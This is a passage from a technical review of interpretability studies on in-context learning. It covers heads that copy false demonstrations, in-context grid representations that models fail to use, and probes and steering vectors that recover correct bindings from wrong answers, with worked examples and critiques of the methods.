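Jiao and colleagues then trained linear probes to detect each operator in the hidden states. With one false demonstration in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the false operator, most clearly in the early to middle layers. The logit lens showed both operators only in the late layers. In their layer-by-layer results, the correct operator's average probability at the last layer fell from 0.53 on clean prompts to 0.39 with one false demonstration, while the false operator's was 0.22. They infer that the model creates a conflict in the earlier layers and resolves it, sometimes wrongly, in the late ones.

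The probes support this less strongly than they seem to. Jiao and colleagues trained each probe to detect whether an operator appeared in any of the demonstrations, even if only one of the four contained it. If a subtraction is added to the prompt, the subtraction probe should detect it. The result shows that the hidden states encode the odd demonstration, but not that the model represents subtraction as a candidate for the query. The accuracy figures also come from prompts that told the models to think step by step, with up to 2,048 tokens of output, whereas the probes and the logit lens used prompts that asked for the operator directly. The internal measurements may therefore describe different errors from the ones that lowered accuracy.

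### Finding and removing the responsible heads

Jiao and colleagues looked for the heads that create the conflict by multiplying two quantities for each head and each demonstration. One is the head's average attention from the last token before the answer to the tokens of that demonstration. The other is the relative change in the head's output when that demonstration becomes false:

$$S = \frac{\lVert o_{\text{false}} - o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}{\lVert o_{\text{clean}} \rVert}$$

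They call heads with a high product vulnerability heads, and found them mostly in the early and middle layers.

To find the heads that resolve the conflict wrongly, they measured how much each head's output directly favours the correct operator over the false one, then scored the head by how much this margin drops when the prompt is corrupted. A head that favours the correct operator by 2 on a clean prompt and by 0.5 on a corrupted one scores 1.5. The highest-scoring heads, which they call susceptible heads, were mostly in the late layers. This is partly an effect of the method. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such direct measurements become less reliable the further a component is from the unembedding, so they tend to pick out late components.

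Jiao and colleagues then removed heads of each type. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on corrupted operator prompts, in percent, after removing 5, 8 and 10 heads.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.6, 4.9, 8.5 | 10.3, 8.4, 8.2 | −0.9, −2.3, −4.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.9, 0.9, 1.6 | 1.6, 1.9, 1.9 | −0.4, −2.1, −4.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0, 11.1, 8.2 | 0.9, 4.3, 1.3 | −0.7, −2.2, −4.4 |
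| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9, 4.6, 2.0 | 1.3, 2.0, 1.4 | −0.9, −2.6, −4.9 |

Removing the selected heads nearly always raised accuracy, while removing random heads always lowered it, so the selected heads do contribute to the errors. Their contribution looks modest. The improvement of over 10% in the paper's abstract comes from the two best of 24 results. It is also a relative gain, so at 60% accuracy an 11% improvement is less than 7 points. In Qwen3 4B, no gain reached 2%, and many of the gains are close to the reported uncertainty of about 1.5. Jiao and colleagues don't report how the removals affect accuracy on clean prompts, where the same heads might be useful.

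Other results suggest that the two groups of heads are connected. Removing vulnerability heads reduced the variation in damage between positions by 12% to 23%, and it lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than removing random heads did. In Qwen3 4B, 10 of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same for both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 vulnerability heads, so the late susceptible heads may be less specific to one task.

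### How much each demonstration contributes

A false demonstration does more harm in some positions than in others, so the demonstrations evidently don't count equally. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* measures their shares on word-level tasks, such as giving a country's capital. Its function vectors are the summed outputs of selected attention heads at the last token of a single prompt. To isolate demonstration $i$, the researchers blocked the last token's attention to all the other demonstrations and recorded the function vector $v_i$ that remained. They then fitted

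$$v \approx \sum_i w_i v_i$$

to the function vector $v$ of the full prompt, using one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. In the main tests on Gemma 2 2B, the fitted vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.925 with the real ones. Even with sub-vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine was often 0.80 to 0.85, so much of the match comes from what all prompts for a task have in common.

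With five demonstrations of countries and capitals, the weights were 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18, so the second demonstration counted about twice as much as the first. Other prompts mixed clear demonstrations with ambiguous ones. When the task is to put verbs into the past tense, "make → made" is clear, but "let → let" is ambiguous because it also fits a rule that copies the word. When the clear demonstrations were in positions 2 and 4, the weights were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01.

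To see how the demonstrations affect one another, the researchers compared the intact model with one in which no demonstration could attend to any other. They summarised the selected heads' attention with two quantities. If $p_i$ is the share that goes to demonstration $i$ out of $n$, then

$$C = \sum_i i\,p_i, \qquad \hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The centre $C$ is the average position, weighted by attention. The normalised entropy $\hat{H}$ is 1 if attention is spread evenly across the demonstrations and 0 if it all goes to one. An invented example with three demonstrations illustrates both measures.

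| Attention shares | Centre | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.75 |

If attention that favours the last demonstration becomes even, the centre moves by −0.30 and the entropy rises. If the attention concentrates on the middle demonstration instead, the centre moves by the same amount but the entropy falls by 0.19. You can't tell from entropy alone which demonstration attracts the attention, as the last two rows show.

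On ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations, letting the demonstrations attend to one another moved the centre of attention towards earlier ones. The paper reports a shift of about −0.4 to −0.6, although its detailed figures for Gemma 2 2B range from −0.13 to −0.66. Most of the centres moved from about 6 to near 5.5, the centre of perfectly even attention, so the shift mostly removes a bias towards recent demonstrations. With three demonstrations, the centre did not consistently move towards earlier ones.

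The paper reports that entropy fell by an average of 0.08 to 0.15 on ambiguous prompts. The figures for Gemma 2 2B average 0.12 with three demonstrations and 0.07 with ten. In the past-tense task with ten demonstrations, the share of attention going to the three clear ones rose from 32% to 61%. The researchers also separately changed where the heads attend and what they copy (the value vectors). Changing where they attend improved the function vector in 146 of 180 ambiguous settings, and changing what they copy improved it in 56.

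Favouring clear demonstrations helps when all of them are true, but a false demonstration can also be clear. In Jiao and colleagues' task, the false demonstration "9 ? 4 = 5" fits only minus, while the true "2 ? 2 = 4" fits both plus and times. Heads that favour clear evidence could give the false demonstration more weight. This is a conjecture, because the ambiguous prompts in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* contained no false demonstrations.

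### What attention weights and head removal can miss

A demonstration's influence on the answer through a head depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives two demonstrations weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Per unit of attention, the first demonstration's value vector raises the correct label's score relative to the wrong label's by 2, and the second's lowers it by 3. The contributions are $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ and $0.4 \times (-3) = -1.2$, which cancel. The head therefore has no direct effect on the choice between the labels, even though all of its attention is on the demonstrations.

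*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. This corrects for differences in length between value vectors, which can be large. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports cases where value vectors with low attention are much longer than others. But the measure doesn't include direction, so it would count both contributions in the example as substantial. The vulnerability score has the same weakness, because it registers any large change in a head's output, whether or not the change favours the false operator.

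Removing a head tests its influence more directly, but the effect can be misleadingly small if other components compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they removed an attention layer, another layer could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports partial compensation for many late heads in Pythia 1B. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues studied a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small and removed three heads that copy the correct name to the output. The correct name's lead over its competitor, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. Removing eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

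Gong and colleagues describe such backups as dormant until the main heads are gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating units are active all along. In their account, a unit contributes

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

to the correct answer, where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the researcher removes the signal from an earlier component. A unit with $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$ subtracts 2 in the intact model and adds 1 once the signal is gone. On true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 units had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative. Whichever account is right, a small effect of removal doesn't show that a head contributes little.

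Removing a head can also exaggerate its importance, and may have done so when Yang and colleagues removed heads from smaller models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that using it can push the model far from its usual range of states. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts disrupts the model less, because it keeps whatever is common to all of them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more components to perform well when the removed ones output zero instead of their average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that harms performance least.

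Removing heads is less likely to exaggerate their importance when the demonstrations are misleading, because removing the selected heads raised accuracy. Incidental damage from the removal would normally lower accuracy, as it did when Jiao and colleagues removed random heads. If other heads that copy the false label compensated for the removed ones, they would hide part of the gain. Both effects would make the selected heads seem less important than they are.

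Halawi and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. Their models had already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean, so without the heads that read labels, a model may simply rely less on the demonstrations and more on those meanings. Jiao and colleagues' operator task largely rules out this explanation, because a model that ignored the demonstrations there would score little better than chance.

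### Failures with and without a false demonstration

The evidence best supports this account for prompts with noisy or conflicting labels or with a false demonstration in an influential position. If the account is right, correcting or moving the false demonstration in such prompts should often change the answer.

Copying false labels does not explain failures on prompts whose demonstrations are all correct but follow an unfamiliar rule. When Xiong and colleagues labelled sentences along a weak direction of the hidden states, every label followed the rule, so the heads had no false label to copy. Even on Jiao and colleagues' operator task, Llama 3.2 3B made many errors when all the demonstrations were correct, so selecting a false one cannot be the reason. Its accuracy was 83% with four demonstrations, 69% with six and 75% with eight. Cho and colleagues point out that copying does not fully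 explain how models succeed either, because the correct label sometimes appears in no demonstration.

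## Can a model represent a structure from its context and still fail to use it?

A model may be unable to answer a simple question about what a prompt describes, even when the prompt is entirely true and the model's hidden states come to reflect that description. The most thorough tests of this use a hidden map on which ordinary words stand for places. They check for failures in which the model represents the information but no later layer uses it.

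### Tracing a grid of words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then generated a list of words by taking a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. Llama 3.1 8B received only this list and had to continue it. Any neighbour of the last word was a correct answer.

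To look for a map inside the model, the researchers took the hidden states after layer 26 of 32. They averaged each word's states over its occurrences in the latest 50 words and plotted the 16 averages on their first two principal components. With 1,400 words of context, the plot resembled the grid, with some distortion. Rings and hexagonal lattices appeared in the same way, and other Llama and Gemma 2 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

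A model can represent a new structure from its context without replacing the old one. When the context arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, the first two principal components still showed the normal order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

The map became clearest shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They also considered a simpler strategy, copying a neighbour from earlier in the list. By their estimate, a word on a 25-word grid has appeared at least once in the first 50 words with probability $1 - (24/25)^{50}$, or 87%, and a perfect copier would then answer correctly. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply, which didn't match the curve this estimate predicts or one that required two appearances. But both curves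 assume flawless copying after a fixed number of appearances, so the mismatch doesn't rule out a model that copies imperfectly and improves with repetition.

### Dirichlet energy and distance correlation

Dirichlet energy measures how close together the hidden states of neighbouring words are. Let $h_i$ be the average hidden state of word $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. The normalised version is

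$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}$$

A lower value means a better match. Without the denominator, a model could reach zero by giving every word the same hidden state.

Distance correlation is the correlation, over all pairs of words, between how far apart their hidden states are and how many steps apart the words are on the map. A higher value means the hidden states match the map more closely.

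Suppose a map has three places in a line and the hidden states also lie on a line. If their positions are 0, 1 and 2, the two neighbouring pairs contribute 1 each and the outer pair adds 4 to the denominator, so the normalised energy is 2/6. If the positions are 0, 2 and 1, the neighbouring pairs contribute 4 and 1, and the energy is 5/6. The distance correlation is 1 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

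On a 4-by-4 grid the two measures can disagree. The values below are calculations that are not in the papers.

| Layout of the 16 hidden states | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All equally far apart | 0.20 | Undefined |
| A perfect square grid | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| The same grid with each column squashed into one point | 0.04 | 0.66 |

The perfect grid scores 0.96 because one distance is measured in a straight line and the other in steps. The energy is the same for the full grid and the squashed one, although a model with the squashed grid couldn't tell which word is two places below another. Low energy alone therefore doesn't show that the model has a usable map.

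### Asking the model to use the map

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use these maps. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The words lay on a 4-by-4 grid, a 5-by-5 grid, or a line of 16 or 25 places. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. Both measures generally showed a map forming as the context grew, although in some combinations it was unstable or later collapsed.

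In the first test, the models had to name a valid next word, with 1,000 random assignments of words to places for each combination of model and map. In one condition, the model continued a walk that formed the start of its own reply. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model gave the next word in its reply, after the markers that separate the two turns. The models named valid words reliably in the first condition and poorly in the second. Both measures were nearly equal in the two conditions, and where they differed, they were slightly better in the second. Longer walks of 1,500 words didn't help.

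Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if it is decodable but plays no causal role in the model's response. In their second test, adaptive world modeling, the model has to apply a rule that the walk never shows, such as "two places down". After the walk, the prompt gives examples that each pair a word with the word two places below it, and the model has to do the same for a new word.

All four models struggled, doing best on the 4-by-4 grid with about 40% accuracy on both the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour from the walk would give 33.3% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid, 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid, and 53.3% and 52.1% on the two lines.

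That strategy never works for two-step rules, but guessing a word that is missing from the examples sometimes does. On a 4-by-4 grid, only eight words have a word two places below them. The prompt uses six of these pairs as examples, and the query comes from one of the other two. Apart from the query, only three words are missing from the examples, and one of them is the answer. Guessing among the three would give 33% accuracy (a calculation that is not in the paper), so a score of 40% is weak evidence that the model uses the grid at all.

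Difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word instead of a walk, accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the 4-by-4 grid.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the hidden states of the same words in the walk and in the rule examples. The normalised energy was higher in the examples, so the map was less faithful there. They take this as further evidence that the models don't use the map when working out the rule. Part of the difference may come from averaging, because averages over fewer occurrences are noisier. A word typically appears several times in a 50-word stretch of the walk but only about once in the examples.

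They then tested four closed reasoning models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they could apply the rule itself. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the size of the grid and the general form of the rule raised accuracy, but not to 100%.

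Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of written reasoning often lowered its accuracy, but removing written reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes raised Flash's accuracy substantially. Nobody outside the companies can inspect the hidden states, so the failures on grids don't show whether these models formed a map. Newer models have overtaken all four and may not show the same collapse.

### The map as a by-product

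A simpler explanation of the original result, which *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Andy Arditi, is that an induction circuit solves the tracing task without a map. Whatever followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so copying it always gives a valid answer.

This also explains why the models failed when the walk was in the user's message. An induction head's match leads to a neighbour if the current token is the last word of the walk. But here the current token is a marker at the start of the reply, so the head has nothing useful to match, as with the arrow in the otter prompt. The circuit can't apply a two-step rule either, because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, never two steps apart.

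Arditi reproduced the rise in accuracy and the grid in Llama 3.1 8B, then zeroed the outputs of selected attention heads. Zeroing the 32 strongest induction heads severely lowered accuracy but left the grid visible. Zeroing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered accuracy and destroyed the grid, while zeroing 32 random heads had little effect. A model can therefore represent the grid and still predict badly, even on the tracing task.

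If induction heads make the predictions, the grid still needs an explanation. Arditi proposes that previous-token heads mix each word's hidden state with that of the word before it. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so a word's hidden state, averaged over many occurrences, contains its own vector plus an average of its neighbours' vectors.

The three-place line shows how this creates a map. (The example is not from any of these sources.) Start with three words whose vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so that they contain no trace of the order. One round of mixing gives

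$$A' = a + b, \qquad B' = b + \tfrac{1}{2}(a + c), \qquad C' = c + b$$

$B'$ is exactly halfway between $A'$ and $C'$. The normalised energy has fallen from 4/6 to 2/6, the same as for the perfect line. No part of the model needed to infer or use a line. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on a grid, and the grid appeared in the first two principal components after one round of mixing.

This is a simplification, because real attention heads transform what they copy. It also doesn't explain why the grid appears so late, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a fuller theory. It assumes that attention connects each word mainly to words related to it on the graph, in proportion to how often those words have occurred. Each layer then replaces a word's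 vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. Over many layers, this averaging removes sharp differences between neighbours faster than gradual differences across the whole graph, and the gradual differences that remain look like a map.

In the theory, the hidden states for a word approach a common vector, with an error of at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{k}$ at position $k$ of the prompt. The map is therefore noisy at first and gets clearer as the context grows. Yang, Tanaka and Hu report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. They do not explain how the attention pattern arises. The theory also predicts the same map whether or not later layers use it.

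### Removing the grid and moving the words

The two readings make different predictions about several experiments.

| Experiment | If the model reads its answer off the map | If the map is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the induction heads but leave the map | Accuracy survives | Accuracy falls |
| Remove the directions that contain the grid | Accuracy falls to near chance | Accuracy hardly changes, unless the induction circuit needs some of the same directions |
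| Put the same words in a different order on the grid | The map stays in the same directions, and the words get new coordinates | The map moves to different directions |

The first row favours the by-product reading. Most of the evidence for the other two comes from a small experiment in Jack Ransome's 2026 blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. He found a three-dimensional subspace that contained most of the grid across ten runs with the same words in the same places. He then removed that subspace from Llama 3.1 8B on ten prompts.

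| Removed | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| The grid subspace | 69.5% |
| The 32 strongest previous-token heads | 28% |
| Those heads and the grid subspace | 20% |

Chance accuracy is 18.8%. Removing the grid lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so the grid has some function but does not determine the answer. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the previous-token heads contribute to the task.

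The induction circuit could also account for the drop. The induction head finds its match for "apple" using information that a previous-token head wrote at the word after an earlier "apple", and the grid is the average of that information over many occurrences. Removing the grid subspace therefore damages the circuit's input as well as the map, so this ablation alone can't settle the question.

Park and colleagues had faced the same difficulty. They changed the first two principal components of the last word's hidden state to match those of a different word, and checked whether the model then predicted a neighbour of that other word. On the grid it did so 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. They describe the components' causal role as real but incomplete. The change may have moved the word on an internal map, but it may equally have made the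 word similar enough to the other one for an induction head to match it.

Moving the words gives a clearer result. The grid occupied nearly the same two-dimensional subspace in every run when Ransome kept the words and their places fixed, but the subspaces were barely aligned when he kept the words and shuffled their places. Mixing would produce this difference because the map's direction depends on how the words are arranged. In the three-word example, the map for the order A, B, C runs along $a - c$, while the map for A, C, B runs along $a - b$. With 16 words, the directions for two random arrangements would typically be close to perpendicular.

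This could explain why the models fail at adaptive world modeling. The weights of the later layers are fixed, so they cannot contain a standard direction for "down" if that direction changes with every arrangement. Attention can still detect that two words' hidden states are close, which helps to identify neighbours but not to tell which neighbour is below. However, Ransome's experiment used a single model and few prompts, so researchers should repeat it on a larger scale before relying heavily on it.

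Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B does infer the graph, as well as using induction circuits. They alternated segments of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the context contained equal amounts of each, both graphs were visible in perpendicular subspaces of the hidden states. They say an induction circuit would have blended the two.

But mixing can also produce perpendicular maps. Suppose that one graph pairs A with B and C with D, and a second pairs A with C and B with D. If each word's vector absorbs half of each partner's vector, the four results form a square. One axis separates A and B from C and D, and the perpendicular axis separates A and C from B and D. Averaging alone therefore gives each graph its own direction. The researchers' own version of the Dirichlet energy didn't fall with more context either, going from 0.785 to 0.828 with an uncertainty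 of 0.076.

They also replaced the last word's hidden state in a ring prompt with the hidden state from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. At layer 30, this transferred 98.7% of the preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours. The patched model even favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the last word in the ring prompt. This doesn't rule out copying from context, because those pairs almost certainly appeared in the 1,400-word grid prompt that the state came from. An induction circuit could have found the neighbours there, in which case the patch only transferred its output.

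### Demonstrations that help the model use the map

A later test suggests that the failure is at least partly reversible (*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, 2026). Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues gave models a walk over a grid of fruit names and a "two places to the right" rule. They preceded this task with up to 32 complete demonstrations, each with its own walk, rule examples and correct answer. The demonstrations assigned the fruits to different places, so the model could not copy an answer from them.

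Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in nine models from seven families, including three Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It rose even when the demonstrations used a map of a different shape. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used only three demonstrations, all of which assigned the words to the same places.

To measure the map, Matsutani and colleagues trained a linear probe that gives each word a position $z$ in two dimensions (four for one of the maps) and estimates the probability that two words are neighbours as

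$$p_{uv} = \sigma\big(\beta - \lVert z_u - z_v \rVert^2\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a trained constant. The probe's ability to rank neighbouring pairs above other pairs hardly changed with more demonstrations, and neither did the normalised Dirichlet energy. Anyone who relied on these two measures would have found no difference between models that failed and models that did much better.

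The demonstrations changed where the map lay. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations could not decode the map from prompts without them, and the hidden states had shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to the map. The energy among the words in the rule examples also fell, so those words reflected the map better than before.

The researchers then erased the map from the walk's hidden states at every layer. They retrained the probe and repeated the erasure because a single round could leave graph information behind. The extra damage from erasing the map, compared with erasing random directions, was greater when the prompt contained demonstrations. This is good evidence that the model relied more on information about which words are neighbours when it had demonstrations. It doesn't show that the model reads coordinates off a map, because finding a neighbour and then that neighbour's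 neighbour would require the same information.

Their prompts also complicate the by-product account. Commas separated the fruits, so the token before each fruit was never a neighbouring fruit, yet the probe still found the map. Previous-token heads could produce this map only in two steps, by copying each fruit to the comma after it and then copying the comma's state to the next fruit.

Matsutani and colleagues concede that greater use of the map is only one cause of the improvement. A model can also learn shortcuts from demonstrations, such as eliminating candidates. Eliminating every word that appears in the rule examples, as an input or an answer, gave 33% on the two-step rule without any map. Even when a model does use its map, the map may have the query word in the wrong place. That binding would be decodable but wrong, and a probe score averaged over all pairs of words could still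 be high.

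## What do probes and steering show about a wrong answer?

A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt leaves nothing to infer:

*clerk: sign; pilot: wait; baker: count; nurse: paint. The task for pilot is:*

The correct answer, "wait", is in the prompt. If the model outputs "count", it has made a binding error: it has attached the wrong item to the queried entity. The pairs are random and new in every prompt, so the model can't infer the answer from a rule or recall it from pretraining. This makes it easier to test whether the hidden state contained the right answer when the model gave the wrong one.

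### Reading the right binding from a wrong answer

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters on prompts like this one. Each prompt contained eight nouns paired with eight action words, then 64 random tokens as interference, then the query. An answer counted as correct if the model scored the right word highest among 25 action words.

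The researchers trained linear probes to read the correct word from the hidden state at the last token of the query. They used separate sets of prompts to train each probe, choose the layer and test the probe. Their main measure was the probe's accuracy on prompts the model got wrong. Picking one of the prompt's eight action words at random would be correct 12.5% of the time. Across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probes beat this baseline by an average of 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6.

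A probe could beat the baseline without reading any binding, for example by favouring the most recent word if the model often misses it. To test for this, the researchers kept the eight pairs and their order fixed and queried each noun in turn. A probe that reads only which words are present, or which came last, would give the same answer to all eight queries and get one right, a score of 12.5%. The probes beat that score by an average of 37.1 points, so they must have read something that depends on the queried noun. Only Pythia 410M, the smallest model, failed this control.

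Still, a probe that gets some of the model's errors right is not necessarily more accurate than the model. Suppose the model and the probe each get half of all prompts right, independently of each other. Each will then be right on half of the other's errors. The control also gives the probe's accuracy over all queries, which can be compared with the model's, though the paper doesn't include this comparison.

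| Model | Model, all prompts | Probe, all queries | Probe, model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 25.9% | 71.4% | 63.9% |
| OPT 1.3B | 53.5% | 75.2% | 65.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.7% | 74.6% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.1% | 51.5% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 27.3% | 21.3% | 13.8% |

In Pythia 1.4B, the hidden state clearly contains far more information about the binding than the model's answers show. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe beat the baseline on prompts the model got wrong but was less accurate than the model overall, so the two may fail on different prompts. In seven of the 16 models, the probe was no more accurate than the model, even though the probe had been trained on 400 labelled prompts in the same format and the model had been given none.

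The effect also seems to depend on the prompt stating the binding directly. When a later instruction in the prompt overwrote a binding, the probe's accuracy on errors in Pythia 1.4B fell close to the baseline.

### Detecting and repairing the errors

If the probe and the model disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning. Ravulapalli and colleagues gave each answer a score equal to the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe and the model disagreed. If the probe is 90% confident in "wait", an answer of "wait" scores 0.9 and an answer of "count" scores −0.9.

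They evaluated the signed score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It beat the model's own confidence (the lead of its top word over the runner-up) by 0.079. The probe's confidence without the sign gained only 0.003, as we would expect if the probe is often confidently right when the model is wrong. But the signed score beat the entropy of the model's own scores, which needs no probe, by only 0.025, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078.

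The researchers then used the probe to change the answers. These prompts had six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like interference. Let $\mu_c$ be the average hidden state at the chosen layer over training prompts whose correct word is $c$. If the model answers $e$ and the probe reads $\hat{c}$, the new state is

$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

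and the remaining layers run as usual. If the two agree, nothing changes. The calculation never uses the correct answer for the test prompt.

The intervention raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 16.8 points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.2% in Pythia 1.4B, but only from 24.7% to 28.7% in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Random directions of the same length repaired 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction matters. The intervention also made 3% to 36% of the previously right answers wrong.

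The results show that later layers respond to this direction as expected, but not that the model was already using it, because the answer comes from the probe and the vector passes it to those layers. Printing the probe's answer instead of the model's would also raise accuracy wherever the probe is more accurate. When the researchers aimed the vector at the correct word instead of the probe's, it corrected up to 100% of errors, but it would have supplied the answer even if the hidden state had contained no information about it.

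In DeepSeek-Coder, even steering toward the correct target repaired only 18% of errors, so the chosen layer has little control over that model's answer. The model could, however, use the information when it was in the prompt: in a separate test, the researchers wrote the probe's answer before the query, and accuracy rose from 27.9% to 68.7%. This gain is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the probe for this model was right on only 21.3% of queries in nominally the same task. The researchers kept no records of individual prompts from the separate test, so they cannot trace the discrepancy.

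They also wrote a second implementation with separate code and ran it on eight models, using four pairs and no interference. The probe was right on 47% to 80% of the models' errors, against a baseline of 25%. Steering replicated less well, repairing at most 18.9% of errors in the four models outside the Pythia family when the layer and strength were fixed.

### A correct probe with no lost information

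When a probe recovers the correct label from the hidden state but the model answers wrongly, the output step has not necessarily discarded the label. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the final hidden state equal $Z$, and let the scores for the two labels be $S = (0, Z - 2)$. Label 0 always has the higher score, so the model is wrong whenever $Z = 1$, but $Z$ can still be recovered from the scores.

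| Correct label | Hidden state | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the label is 1. A probe of the hidden state is right on every one of these errors. The output scores also retain the information needed to determine $Z$, because the score for label 1 is −2 when the correct label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The scores are biased towards label 0, and adding 1.5 to the score for label 1 would correct every answer.

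In general, if $R$ is the final hidden state and $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the label, the information lost between the hidden state and the scores is

$$I(Z; R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid R)$$

In the example, both terms are zero. Comparing a probe with the model's answer $\hat{Z}$ instead involves $H(Z \mid \hat{Z})$, which is one bit here because the answer is always 0 and so carries no information about $Z$.

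Testing a probe only on errors can also be misleading. In this example, the correct label for every error is 1, so a "probe" that ignored the hidden state and always output 1 would score 100%. Querying each noun in turn guards against this, because a probe with a constant output would fail that control.

To look for lost information directly, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on the final hidden state of Pythia 1.4B and another on the model's scores for the 25 action words. They tested both on prompts with new wording and compared their log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. For the fully trained model, the difference on the 193 errors was 0.007 in favour of the scores, with an interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so they detected no advantage for the hidden state.

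The test was too weak to rule out a loss. The hidden-state decoder got 14.0% of the errors right and the score decoder 18.1%, while guessing among the six words in the prompt would give 16.7%. At an early checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, the score decoder had a large advantage of 1.811. That advantage can't come from extra information in the scores, because the model computes them from the hidden state. The hidden-state decoder had far more inputs and only about 20 training examples per word, so it probably overfitted and made confident mistakes.

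Other results suggest that the scores contain part of the answer. The correct word ranked second on 12 of 232 errors at the early checkpoint and on 43 of 193 at the end of training. In a related task, six models had to track a variable's value through Python programs. Probes recovered the value on many errors, but never did better than the models' own scores.

### Repair at different stages of training

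Ravulapalli and Chadha repeated the steering experiment at checkpoints from Pythia 1.4B's pretraining. They used vectors that pointed towards the correct word, towards the word the probe read, or in a random direction. The table shows how many errors each vector repaired.

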